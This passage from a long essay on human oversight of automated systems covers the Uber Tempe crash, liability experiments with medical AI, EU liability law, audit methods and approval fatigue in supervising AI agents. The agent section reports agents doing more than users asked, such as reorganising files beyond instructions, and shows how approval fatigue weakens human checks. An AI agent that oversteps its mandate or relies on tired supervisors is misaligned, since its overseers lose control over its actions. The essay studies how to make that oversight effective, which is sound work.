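Crootof and colleagues describe the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* and another ship, which killed ten sailors. The destroyer's new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode, without knowing that this removed safeguards against crew members transferring the steering by accident. The indicator showing which station had control was too small for the two helmsmen to notice. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, and he later pleaded guilty to a lesser charge.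 The Navy also committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press and plaintiffs blamed the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known the machine had malfunctioned, and that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. Operators seem most at risk of unfair blame when an accident attracts immediate publicity and they appear to have had a chance to prevent it. Elish's argument is about public perceptions, so it does not establish how courts treat operators.

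### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data:

- 5.6 seconds before impact: The car's radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle.
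- 5.2 to 1.5 seconds: The classification keeps changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each change discards the record of her earlier movements, so the software cannot work out that she is crossing.
- 1.2 seconds: The software calculates that a collision is imminent. It suppresses braking for one second, without alerting the safety driver.
- 0.2 seconds: The car sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually.
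- 0.02 seconds: The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, turns the wheel. The car hits Herzberg at about 39 mph.

Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently, and they relied on the safety driver to step in. Uber had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, the Volvo system avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions of the crash and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

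Vasquez was looking down towards the centre console from about six seconds before the impact until the last second. She had looked there for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and the NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone and that the show was playing on the passenger seat.

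Vasquez would probably have had time to stop. The car first detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away, with a clear line of sight, while traveling at 44 mph, or about 65 feet a second. If Vasquez had needed two seconds to react and then braked as hard as the road allowed, she would have stopped in roughly 200 feet. That left her about two seconds to decide whether the car would brake by itself. She had a real chance to act, though a smaller one than an ordinary driver, who does not wait to see what the car will do.

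Uber's managers had made inattention more likely and more dangerous. In autumn 2017 they cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, while other companies, such as Cruise, used two (Fortune, 2019). The division running the tests had no dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. It had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules in under a year, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's videos before the crash.

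The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber later put a second person back in each car, installed cameras that trigger a chime when the driver looks away, and changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's automatic braking could stay on.

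Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide but declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that, with only one person in the car, a crash was "not a question of if but when". Uber had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death. If the case had gone to trial, the family's lawyers could not have used the NTSB's report as evidence, because federal law bars it from civil claims for damages.

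The Tempe crash is only a partial example of a moral crumple zone, because Vasquez knew her job, could brake and had time to do so. Attention drifts involuntarily during long periods of monitoring, but Vasquez chose to start a television show. The criminal case was still unfair in separating her conduct so completely from the company's decisions, since a lapse by one employee should not have been enough to kill someone.

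### Four outcomes for a clinician

Doctors are more often in the opposite position, in which following the machine protects them. Suppose a clinician and an AI tool disagree about a treatment, and one of them is right:

| | Clinician follows the AI | Clinician overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | The patient does well, and nobody looks for someone to blame | The patient comes to harm. The clinician is the obvious person to blame, because the right advice is on record |
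| AI wrong | The patient comes to harm. People may blame the clinician, the hospital or the provider, but jurors are likely to judge the clinician less harshly than for overriding good advice | The patient does well, and few people learn that the clinician prevented a mistake |

The evidence on jurors comes mainly from experiments with invented cases. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked US adults to judge a doctor whose choice of chemotherapy dose had harmed a patient with ovarian cancer. The doctor gave either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the AI had either recommended that dose or advised the other. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where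 courts rely heavily on medical experts whom they appoint themselves. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was, from 1 to 7:

| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,356 US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| 1,202 US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
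| 1,358 German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| 248 German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In 2020, participants rated a doctor's choice of dose 1.22 points less reasonable if the AI had advised against it, even though the dose and the resulting harm were the same. This held for both standard and nonstandard doses. Three years later, the drop among Americans was 0.42 points. Among German doctors, it was clear only when the doctor being judged had given a nonstandard dose against the AI's advice. Nearly all the average ratings were above the midpoint of the scale, so participants generally leaned towards finding the doctor reasonable.

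These ratings may not match real verdicts, since real jurors hear opposing experts and discuss the case with each other. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports a common prediction that, under American law, the safest way to use medical AI is to confirm what a doctor already planned to do. The results count against this prediction because doctors who rejected an AI's recommendation of nonstandard care gained no clear protection.

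AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, reports that people see radiologists as more liable for a missed finding if the radiologists contradicted an AI than if they used no AI. Penn State describes another mock-jury study in which perceived liability also depended on how the AI fitted into the radiologist's workflow.

This pattern can put a doctor's interests in conflict with her patient's. Suppose she disagrees with the AI and thinks it has a 40% chance of being right. Over 100 such cases, following it would harm 60 patients and overriding it would harm 40. If every harmed patient sues, and wins 10% of the time when she followed the AI and 20% when she overrode it, she can expect to lose six claims by following and eight by overriding. Following the AI is then legally safer for her, even though it harms 20 more patients.

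More generally, let *p* be the chance that the AI is right, *f* the chance that an injured patient wins after she followed it, and *r* the chance after she rejected it. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, following exposes her to less liability when

(1 − *p*) × *f* < *p* × *r*

With these figures, that is true whenever *p* is above one third, but overriding is better for the patient until *p* reaches one half, so the conflict exists only between those two values. The percentages are invented, and nobody can convert the experiments' ratings into chances of losing a claim. Tobia and colleagues say a doctor who is confident that the AI's advice will cause harm should reject it, because avoiding the injury also avoids the claim.

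### What the human is there to do

A hospital that wants a doctor to correct the AI may discourage her from doing so by holding her responsible for the result. Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers overlook such conflicts because they seldom decide what the human is supposed to do. They call one common mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers see a weakness in the machine, add a person with the matching strength, and assume the two will work well together.

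Their list contains nine possible roles:

- Corrective: fix errors, allow for unusual circumstances or counter bias.
- Resilience: take over, or shut the system down, when it fails.
- Justificatory: give reasons that the person affected can accept or contest.
- Dignitary: treat that person with respect.
- Accountability: bear legal or moral responsibility.
- Stand-in: show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation.
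- Friction: slow the process down, for instance by approving automated trades one at a time.
- "Warm body": keep a human in a job.
- Interface: help people use the system, as a tax adviser does by entering a client's details.

These roles need different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who explains a decision must understand how the system reached it but need not be able to change it. Someone there only to take the blame needs no powers. If a law requires a human in an automated lorry, Crootof and colleagues want it to be clear whether she is there to prevent crashes, protect drivers' jobs or absorb liability.

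Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud shows why human correction of machine decisions needs testing. The system, called MIDAS, accused claimants of fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without human involvement. An audit later found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% when a human had reviewed the case. The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, so the gap does not measure how much reviewers helped. But even with human review, the process was unreliable, because nearly half its accusations were false.

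Lawmakers may often leave the human's role vague because they cannot agree on one. A member who wants to protect jobs and another who wants fewer errors can both vote for "human oversight". The vagueness does not help the person doing the job, who may later discover in court that her role was to be accountable for the decision.

### Liability in the EU

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims who sue over someone's fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the fault had caused the AI's harmful output. Bauer, a compliance consultant, reports in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) that the Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025 and has not replaced it.

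The withdrawal probably made little difference to decisions that people make with an AI's advice. According to its preamble, the proposal did not need to cover harm from a human decision that merely took such advice into account, because the victim could trace the harm to the human. A patient whose radiologist wrongly agreed with the software would probably have gained nothing from the proposal. This reasoning treats the person who decided last as the cause, even if the machine's answer changed what she saw.

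Such a patient can still sue the radiologist or hospital for negligence under national law. She may also have a claim against the software's manufacturer under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive covers software placed on the market after that date and requires proof that a defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a 2025 review, warns that opaque AI makes it hard to establish what caused a clinical error. The directive addresses this difficulty by requiring disclosure of evidence and allowing courts to presume defect and causation. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions, one of which applies where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

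If a defect and a doctor's mistake both contributed to the injury, the doctor's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. The manufacturer can seek a contribution from the doctor or hospital afterwards, where national law allows this. But a missed tumour does not prove a defect. If software misses one tumour in 100 and its manufacturer clearly disclosed this, a court may find that it was as safe as people were entitled to expect. The patient would then have to rely on her negligence claim.

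The directive covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not a lost job opportunity. An applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly ranked 140th would therefore have to rely on other laws, such as those on discrimination or data protection.

### Moving liability to organisations

Radiologists disagree about who should be legally responsible for an AI's mistakes. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to bear responsibility, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

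The best reason to move liability to deployers and providers is that they control more of what causes mistakes. A provider chooses how many false alarms to accept to catch one more tumour, and a hospital decides how long a radiologist has for each scan. Both can examine thousands of results, while the radiologist may never learn what happened to her patients. If the hospital halves her reading time and she alone is liable for missed tumours, it saves money by making her work more dangerous for patients. Making the hospital liable gives it a reason to weigh the saving against the harm.

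Bauer adds that outsiders cannot see whether staff can really override a system, so a provider's promise to pay when oversight fails could be useful evidence that the oversight works. But the promise is worth only as much as the provider can afford to pay, and he notes that insurers began excluding generative AI from some cover in January 2026. Governments that move liability to small companies may therefore also need to require insurance.

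One objection to this is that operators need a reason to take care. Someone who is never held responsible for mistakes may stop checking, and her employer cannot watch her all day. The experiments described earlier give this objection mixed support, because accountability reduced errors among students but made no significant difference among airline pilots. If only providers were liable, hospitals could also use tools carelessly without being liable, for instance by using software designed for adults on children.

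Organisations can pay for the harm without excusing everything their staff do. An employer that pays for mistakes has a reason to train and supervise its employees, and a professional regulator can still discipline a doctor who signs reports without opening the scans. The operator should answer for what she could control, such as whether she examined the scan, and not for every bad result. If she examined the scan properly and had a sensible reason to disagree with the software, punishing her for being wrong would only teach her colleagues to agree with it.

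Under such a rule, Vasquez would still be responsible for taking her eyes off the road. Uber would owe compensation for Herzberg's death whether or not Vasquez was at fault. It would also have to justify in public why it had put only one person in the car and switched off the automatic braking that might have saved Herzberg.

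## Ways of keeping human review effective

After the Tempe crash, Uber made it easier for its safety drivers to stay alert. Other organisations can also change the conditions in which people check machines. Most remedies take time or money, and the evidence for several popular ones is weaker than their supporters suggest.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

Reviewers who see the machine's answer first are more likely to accept it because of anchoring. Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing function" for a step that makes reviewers think before they can accept the answer, such as scoring a CV before seeing how the machine ranked it.

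Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran a well-known test of ways to keep human review effective. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw either.

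| Participants who chose the right ingredient to replace | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| On all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, 48% of people with a forcing step followed it, compared with 64% of those who saw the explanation immediately. Forcing steps therefore reduced over-reliance, but people with no AI still did far better on those questions. Forcing steps also barely changed overall accuracy. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that accuracy on the other three-quarters fell from about 72% to 67%. Forcing steps seem to have replaced some errors of over-reliance with errors of under-reliance. A hospital might welcome this if missed tumours do much more harm than unnecessary scans.

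When the AI was wrong, the forcing steps helped participants who enjoy demanding thinking to find the best replacement, but had no clear effect on other participants. Participants also found the software more complex with a forcing step than without one.

Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, and three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained errors. One group first had to identify the assumptions behind each plan, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

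Ghosh and colleagues write in their summary that the questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance". People who answered them accepted fewer flawed drafts than people who answered the "what if" questions, but neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions. In an analysis that adjusted for individual differences, the assumptions group was less accurate than the group with no questions. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so an employer could not find the better method by asking staff which they prefer.

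In the trial of 70 clinicians described earlier, those who gave their own opinion first were also no more accurate than those who saw the AI's opinion first. A better reason to record the reviewer's answer first is that her employer can then see how often she changes her mind and whether the change is an improvement. But she has to do the whole task herself and then compare the answers, which loses most of the time the machine was supposed to save. Employers could limit the extra work by requiring this only for serious decisions and a random sample of the others.

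### Uncertainty and explanations

Showing the machine's confidence should help a reviewer decide where to focus her attention. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), people rely less on a chatbot's answers when it expresses uncertainty in the first person, such as "I'm not sure". This is an improvement only if the answers people reject are mostly wrong. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, adding a confidence percentage to an explanation when the AI was uncertain made no significant difference. The clinicians who read knee scans did not heed low confidence either.

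A hospital could instead hide the tool's low-confidence diagnoses, so that clinicians have to read those scans unaided. This would also hide the low-confidence diagnoses that were right, and it would not protect against mistakes the tool makes with high confidence.

Explanations have a similar problem, because a good explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. The explanations made people more accurate because most of the extra agreement was with correct advice, but they did not help people tell good advice from bad. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a chatbot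 experiment in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot cited sources or gave an inconsistent explanation.

An explanation is most useful when it makes an answer quick to check. Solving a maze takes effort, but anyone can see whether a line drawn through it crosses a wall. *AI Watchdog* reports that across five experiments with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. A hiring tool that describes an applicant as having "leadership potential" gives the manager nothing to check. If the tool highlights the line of the CV that mentions a required licence, she can confirm in seconds that the licence is listed, but the highlight won't help her find a second licence that the tool overlooked.

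### Time, authority and incentives

These displays help only if reviewers have time to use them. Suppose a benefits agency asks one person to check 400 machine decisions in an eight-hour day. She has 72 seconds for each case if she takes no breaks. If a proper check takes five minutes, she can complete only 96 in a day, so the agency would need at least five reviewers to check all 400.

An agency could also divide a reviewer's time unevenly. If she spends 30 seconds on each of 340 routine cases, she has just over five minutes for each of the remaining 60. This works well if most of the machine's errors are among the 60. But if the agency sorts cases by the machine's confidence, its confident mistakes will be among the 340, so she should also thoroughly examine a random sample of the routine cases.

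*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When cases exceed it, the organisation has to slow the system down, pause less urgent work or add staff. These measures reduce the savings that probably persuaded the organisation to buy the software.

Reviewers also need to know what their job is. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops in which 12 experienced graders had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's marking of 82 test answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by re-marking every answer, which they found inefficient and frustrating. They wanted clearer responsibilities, confidence scores and ways to sort the answers, so that they could look first for students whom the AI had wrongly failed. When the graders designed interfaces, two of the four groups left out the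 "accept" and "reject" buttons for individual tests. That would discourage graders from re-marking everything, but if a university adopted the design, the law might treat grades on unread tests as solely automated decisions.

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. The tutors found the work manageable but repetitive, and they could not tell whether their comments improved the assistant. In the ninth week, the researchers added features to the software. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review made the work more interesting, and a page for sharing unusual conversations gave them a sense of community. But these features did not resolve the tutors' doubts that their comments mattered,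 because the researchers had used the comments to change the assistant only once.

Both studies were small and examined how people felt about the work, so they cannot show that happier reviewers catch more errors. Still, it is plausible that people check less carefully when their checks seem to change nothing. An employer can address this by telling reviewers what happened to the cases they changed, although someone then has to follow up on those cases.

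Reviewers also need enough time to use their authority to override the machine. If agreeing takes one click and overriding requires a written reason and a supervisor's approval, a reviewer with 72 seconds per case cannot disagree often. Such requirements may prevent careless overrides. The agency could also ask for reasons in a random share of the cases where the reviewer agrees, so that agreeing is not the easy option.

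Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and choosing reviewers who do not benefit when an output is approved. They base these recommendations on earlier research and did not test them, but Australia's Robodebt scheme, with its volume targets, is a good example of what they want to prevent.

### Override rates, planted errors and audits

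An employer that has paid for better conditions will want to know whether its reviewers now catch the machine's mistakes. The cheapest figure to collect is the override rate, which the software can record automatically. Consider what two different rates could mean for 400 decisions:

| Overrides | If the machine was wrong in | Then the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (2%) | 8 cases | may have caught every error |
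| 8 (2%) | 80 cases | missed at least 72 errors |
| 120 (30%) | 120 cases | may have caught every error |
| 120 (30%) | 20 cases | rejected at least 100 correct outputs |

A low override rate can come from an excellent machine or an inattentive reviewer, and a high rate from a poor machine or a reviewer who distrusts a good one. Even if a reviewer overrides as many decisions as the machine gets wrong, she may have overridden the wrong ones. A change in the rate is a better reason to investigate than its level. If she starts approving cases twice as fast while her override rate falls, she may be tired, or the supplier may have improved the software.

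An employer can measure how well a reviewer catches errors by planting outputs it knows are wrong and counting how many she rejects. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Suppose a benefits reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors. Her detection rate is 70%, but with so few tests the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. If she catches 70 of 100, the interval narrows to between 60% and 79%. Planting errors in 1% of her 400 daily cases would produce 100 tests in five weeks.

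Errors planted to test a reviewer have to resemble the machine's real ones, or she will seem better at catching errors than she is. Someone must also remove any planted errors she accepts before they affect a claimant. The employer also needs to count the correct outputs she rejects, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that when reviewers miss planted errors, the employer should give them a break, different work or more training. They also warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. If managers use the results to discipline people, reviewers have a reason to learn what the tests look like instead of getting better at their job.

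Planted errors test only for mistakes somebody has thought of. To find others, a second person can decide a random sample of real cases without seeing what the machine or the reviewer decided. The sample should include cases where the reviewer agreed with the machine, since an audit of overrides alone would miss every machine error the reviewer accepted.

Small audits can be falsely reassuring. If an auditor finds no mistakes in 50 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, or roughly 120 mistakes in a week of 2,000 decisions. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 cases without a mistake, or 25 hours of auditing at five minutes per case. In hiring or sentencing, the auditor may also be wrong, so the audit measures how often the auditor and reviewer agree rather than how often the reviewer is right.

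### Practice without the machine

A reviewer who passes these tests today may do worse in ten years if she never makes decisions without AI. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task themselves, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests reserving a share of decisions for humans. Neither source includes a test of how much practice is enough.

Aviation regulators have the most experience with this problem. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. Since 2019, FAA rules have required US airlines to give pilots simulator training in recovering from a full stall, flying by hand with unreliable airspeed readings, and flying departures and arrivals by hand. The crew of Air France 447 needed the first two skills and had hardly practised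 them.

In the tests of Boeing 747 pilots, navigation and diagnosis had declined more than handling of the controls, which suggests that practice in flying by hand is not enough. Practice for a radiologist or benefits officer should similarly include finding the problem and deciding what to do about it, rather than only operating the software with one feature switched off.

If the benefits agency reserved 5% of its 400 daily cases for unaided decisions, the reviewer would have 20 to decide. At five minutes each, these cases would take 100 minutes, about a fifth of her day. The agency would also learn how accurate she is without the machine. But if the machine is much more accurate than she is, those 20 claimants would get worse decisions for the sake of her training. Practising on old cases with known outcomes would be fairer, as pilots practise in simulators. A hospital could use scans from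 patients whose biopsy results are in their files.

### Supervising AI agents

AI agents make the shortage of time worse. An agent completes a task through a series of actions, such as editing files, running commands and sending emails. Making it ask before each action, as a safeguard, can overload its supervisor. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares an agent system that refers five actions a day to its supervisor with one that refers 500. Although the second seems more cautious, its supervisor may approve a dangerous action because by the 300th harmless request she is tired and used to clicking "approve".

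That comparison is hypothetical, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that supports it. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one of the agent's approval requests to each tester with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, though part of the fall could be because testers who click through quickly may reach 50 requests more often. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, and Anthropic was justifying its decision to replace most of these requests with an automated check. Even with these limitations, human approval was a poor safeguard in this experiment, failing in about six cases out of seven.

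Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests. Like any override rate, this figure alone is weak evidence of how well people review, because most commands are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. They may find it easier to object when they can see what the agent intends to do, or the plans may be wrong more often. Reviewing a plan doesn't replace checking the result, because an agent can depart from its plan.

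Many requests also give the supervisor too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request did not make clear what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup program looks routine, but the supervisor cannot see the program's code.

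A better approach is to save her attention for actions that could do serious harm. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by how much damage they could cause and whether anyone can undo them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes three levels, which for an office agent might look like this:

| Action | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|
| Read a file or search the web | Nothing at the time, but she can check the log later |
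| Save a draft email | Receives a notice and has perhaps 30 seconds to cancel |
| Pay an invoice or permanently delete records | Approves, changes or rejects it before the agent continues |

If sorting reduces 500 requests to ten, a supervisor with an hour a day can give each one six minutes instead of about seven seconds. The 30-second notice does not help if she is at lunch, so that level should include only actions she can still undo later.

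The main risk is putting an action at the wrong level. When reviewers in *Oversight Has a Capacity* labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not, their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An organisation should therefore set the levels in advance instead of leaving each supervisor to choose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that software could also learn the levels from what a user usually approves. This seems unwise, because a tired supervisor's approvals would teach the agent to ask her less often. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than trust.

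Limits on permissions work even when nobody is paying attention. An agent that can read a company's accounts but has no access to its bank cannot pay a false invoice. But supervisors cannot express everything they want through permissions. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permitted workspace but still did more than the user had asked. For example, an agent with permission to edit a folder might correct one spreadsheet as instructed and then reorganise the other 50.

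An organisation can make an AI agent's actions reversible by keeping earlier versions of files, holding outgoing emails for an hour and delaying permanent deletion for a month. The supervisor can then review a finished piece of work as a whole and undo what she did not want. She also needs the authority to stop the agent and withdraw its access. Holding actions back slows the agent and helps only if somebody checks them before the delay ends. Some actions, such as publishing a secret, cannot be undone and still need approval beforehand. Anthropic advises people to review the agent's actions personally when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

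### Approval before a system is used

None of these remedies addresses whether the organisation should be using the machine at all. Green argues that a promise of human oversight helps governments justify flawed systems. He proposes what he calls institutional oversight, in which a public agency would have to make the case for a high-stakes system before adopting it.

The agency would first write a report on whether the system is suitable. Some uses would be forbidden however accurate the system was, and Green gives police facial recognition as an example. For other uses, the software's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the system is, judged by open and rigorous tests. If the decision needs little discretion and the system is trustworthy, software could do most of the work. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the system is untrustworthy,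 people should decide without it. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, with help from software only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

If the agency's plan includes human review, the agency would also have to show that the review works. Green suggests running experiments first with members of the public, who are easy to recruit, and then with the staff who would do the reviews. The agency would publish its report and seek democratic approval. For local government, his model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires a public meeting and then the council's approval before city departments use surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could invite public comments and respond to them, as they already do when they make regulations.

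Green does not estimate what this would cost. Suppose a council tests a housing tool by having 20 officers each decide 50 old cases with it and 50 similar ones without it. At five minutes a case, this would take about 167 hours, or 21 working days for one person. The council would also need someone to design the test and work out the right answers. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that such tests require expertise in psychology or related fields, that their results may not apply elsewhere, and that it is unclear how often to repeat them when software or staff change. They suggest combining tests with checklists, which are cheaper but can record that a reviewer has been trained without showing that she catches errors.

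Delay can also harm people. If officials wrongly refuse 10% of 10,000 claims a year and a new tool would reduce that to 6%, each month of delay leads to about 33 more wrong refusals. But the agency cannot know that the tool would help until somebody has tested it. Michigan's fraud system is the best argument for accepting some delay. So many of its automated accusations were false that checking even 20 by hand before launch would almost certainly have revealed the problem.

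Democratic approval may not protect everyone. A council may approve a system that treats benefit claimants or migrants badly because few of its voters are affected. Claimants would still need rights they can enforce in court. Public approval does make it harder for senior officials to blame a caseworker later, since the officials' reasons for adopting the system are on record.

The full procedure seems worthwhile for systems that can take away someone's income, home or liberty, but excessive for one that sorts a council's post. Agencies could reduce the delay by sharing test results and by trying a system on a few cases while staff decide the rest. Approval should also expire, because the way people use a system can change. Virginia's judges followed their risk score less after the first two years, so a test from before the launch would soon have been a misleading guide to how they used it.
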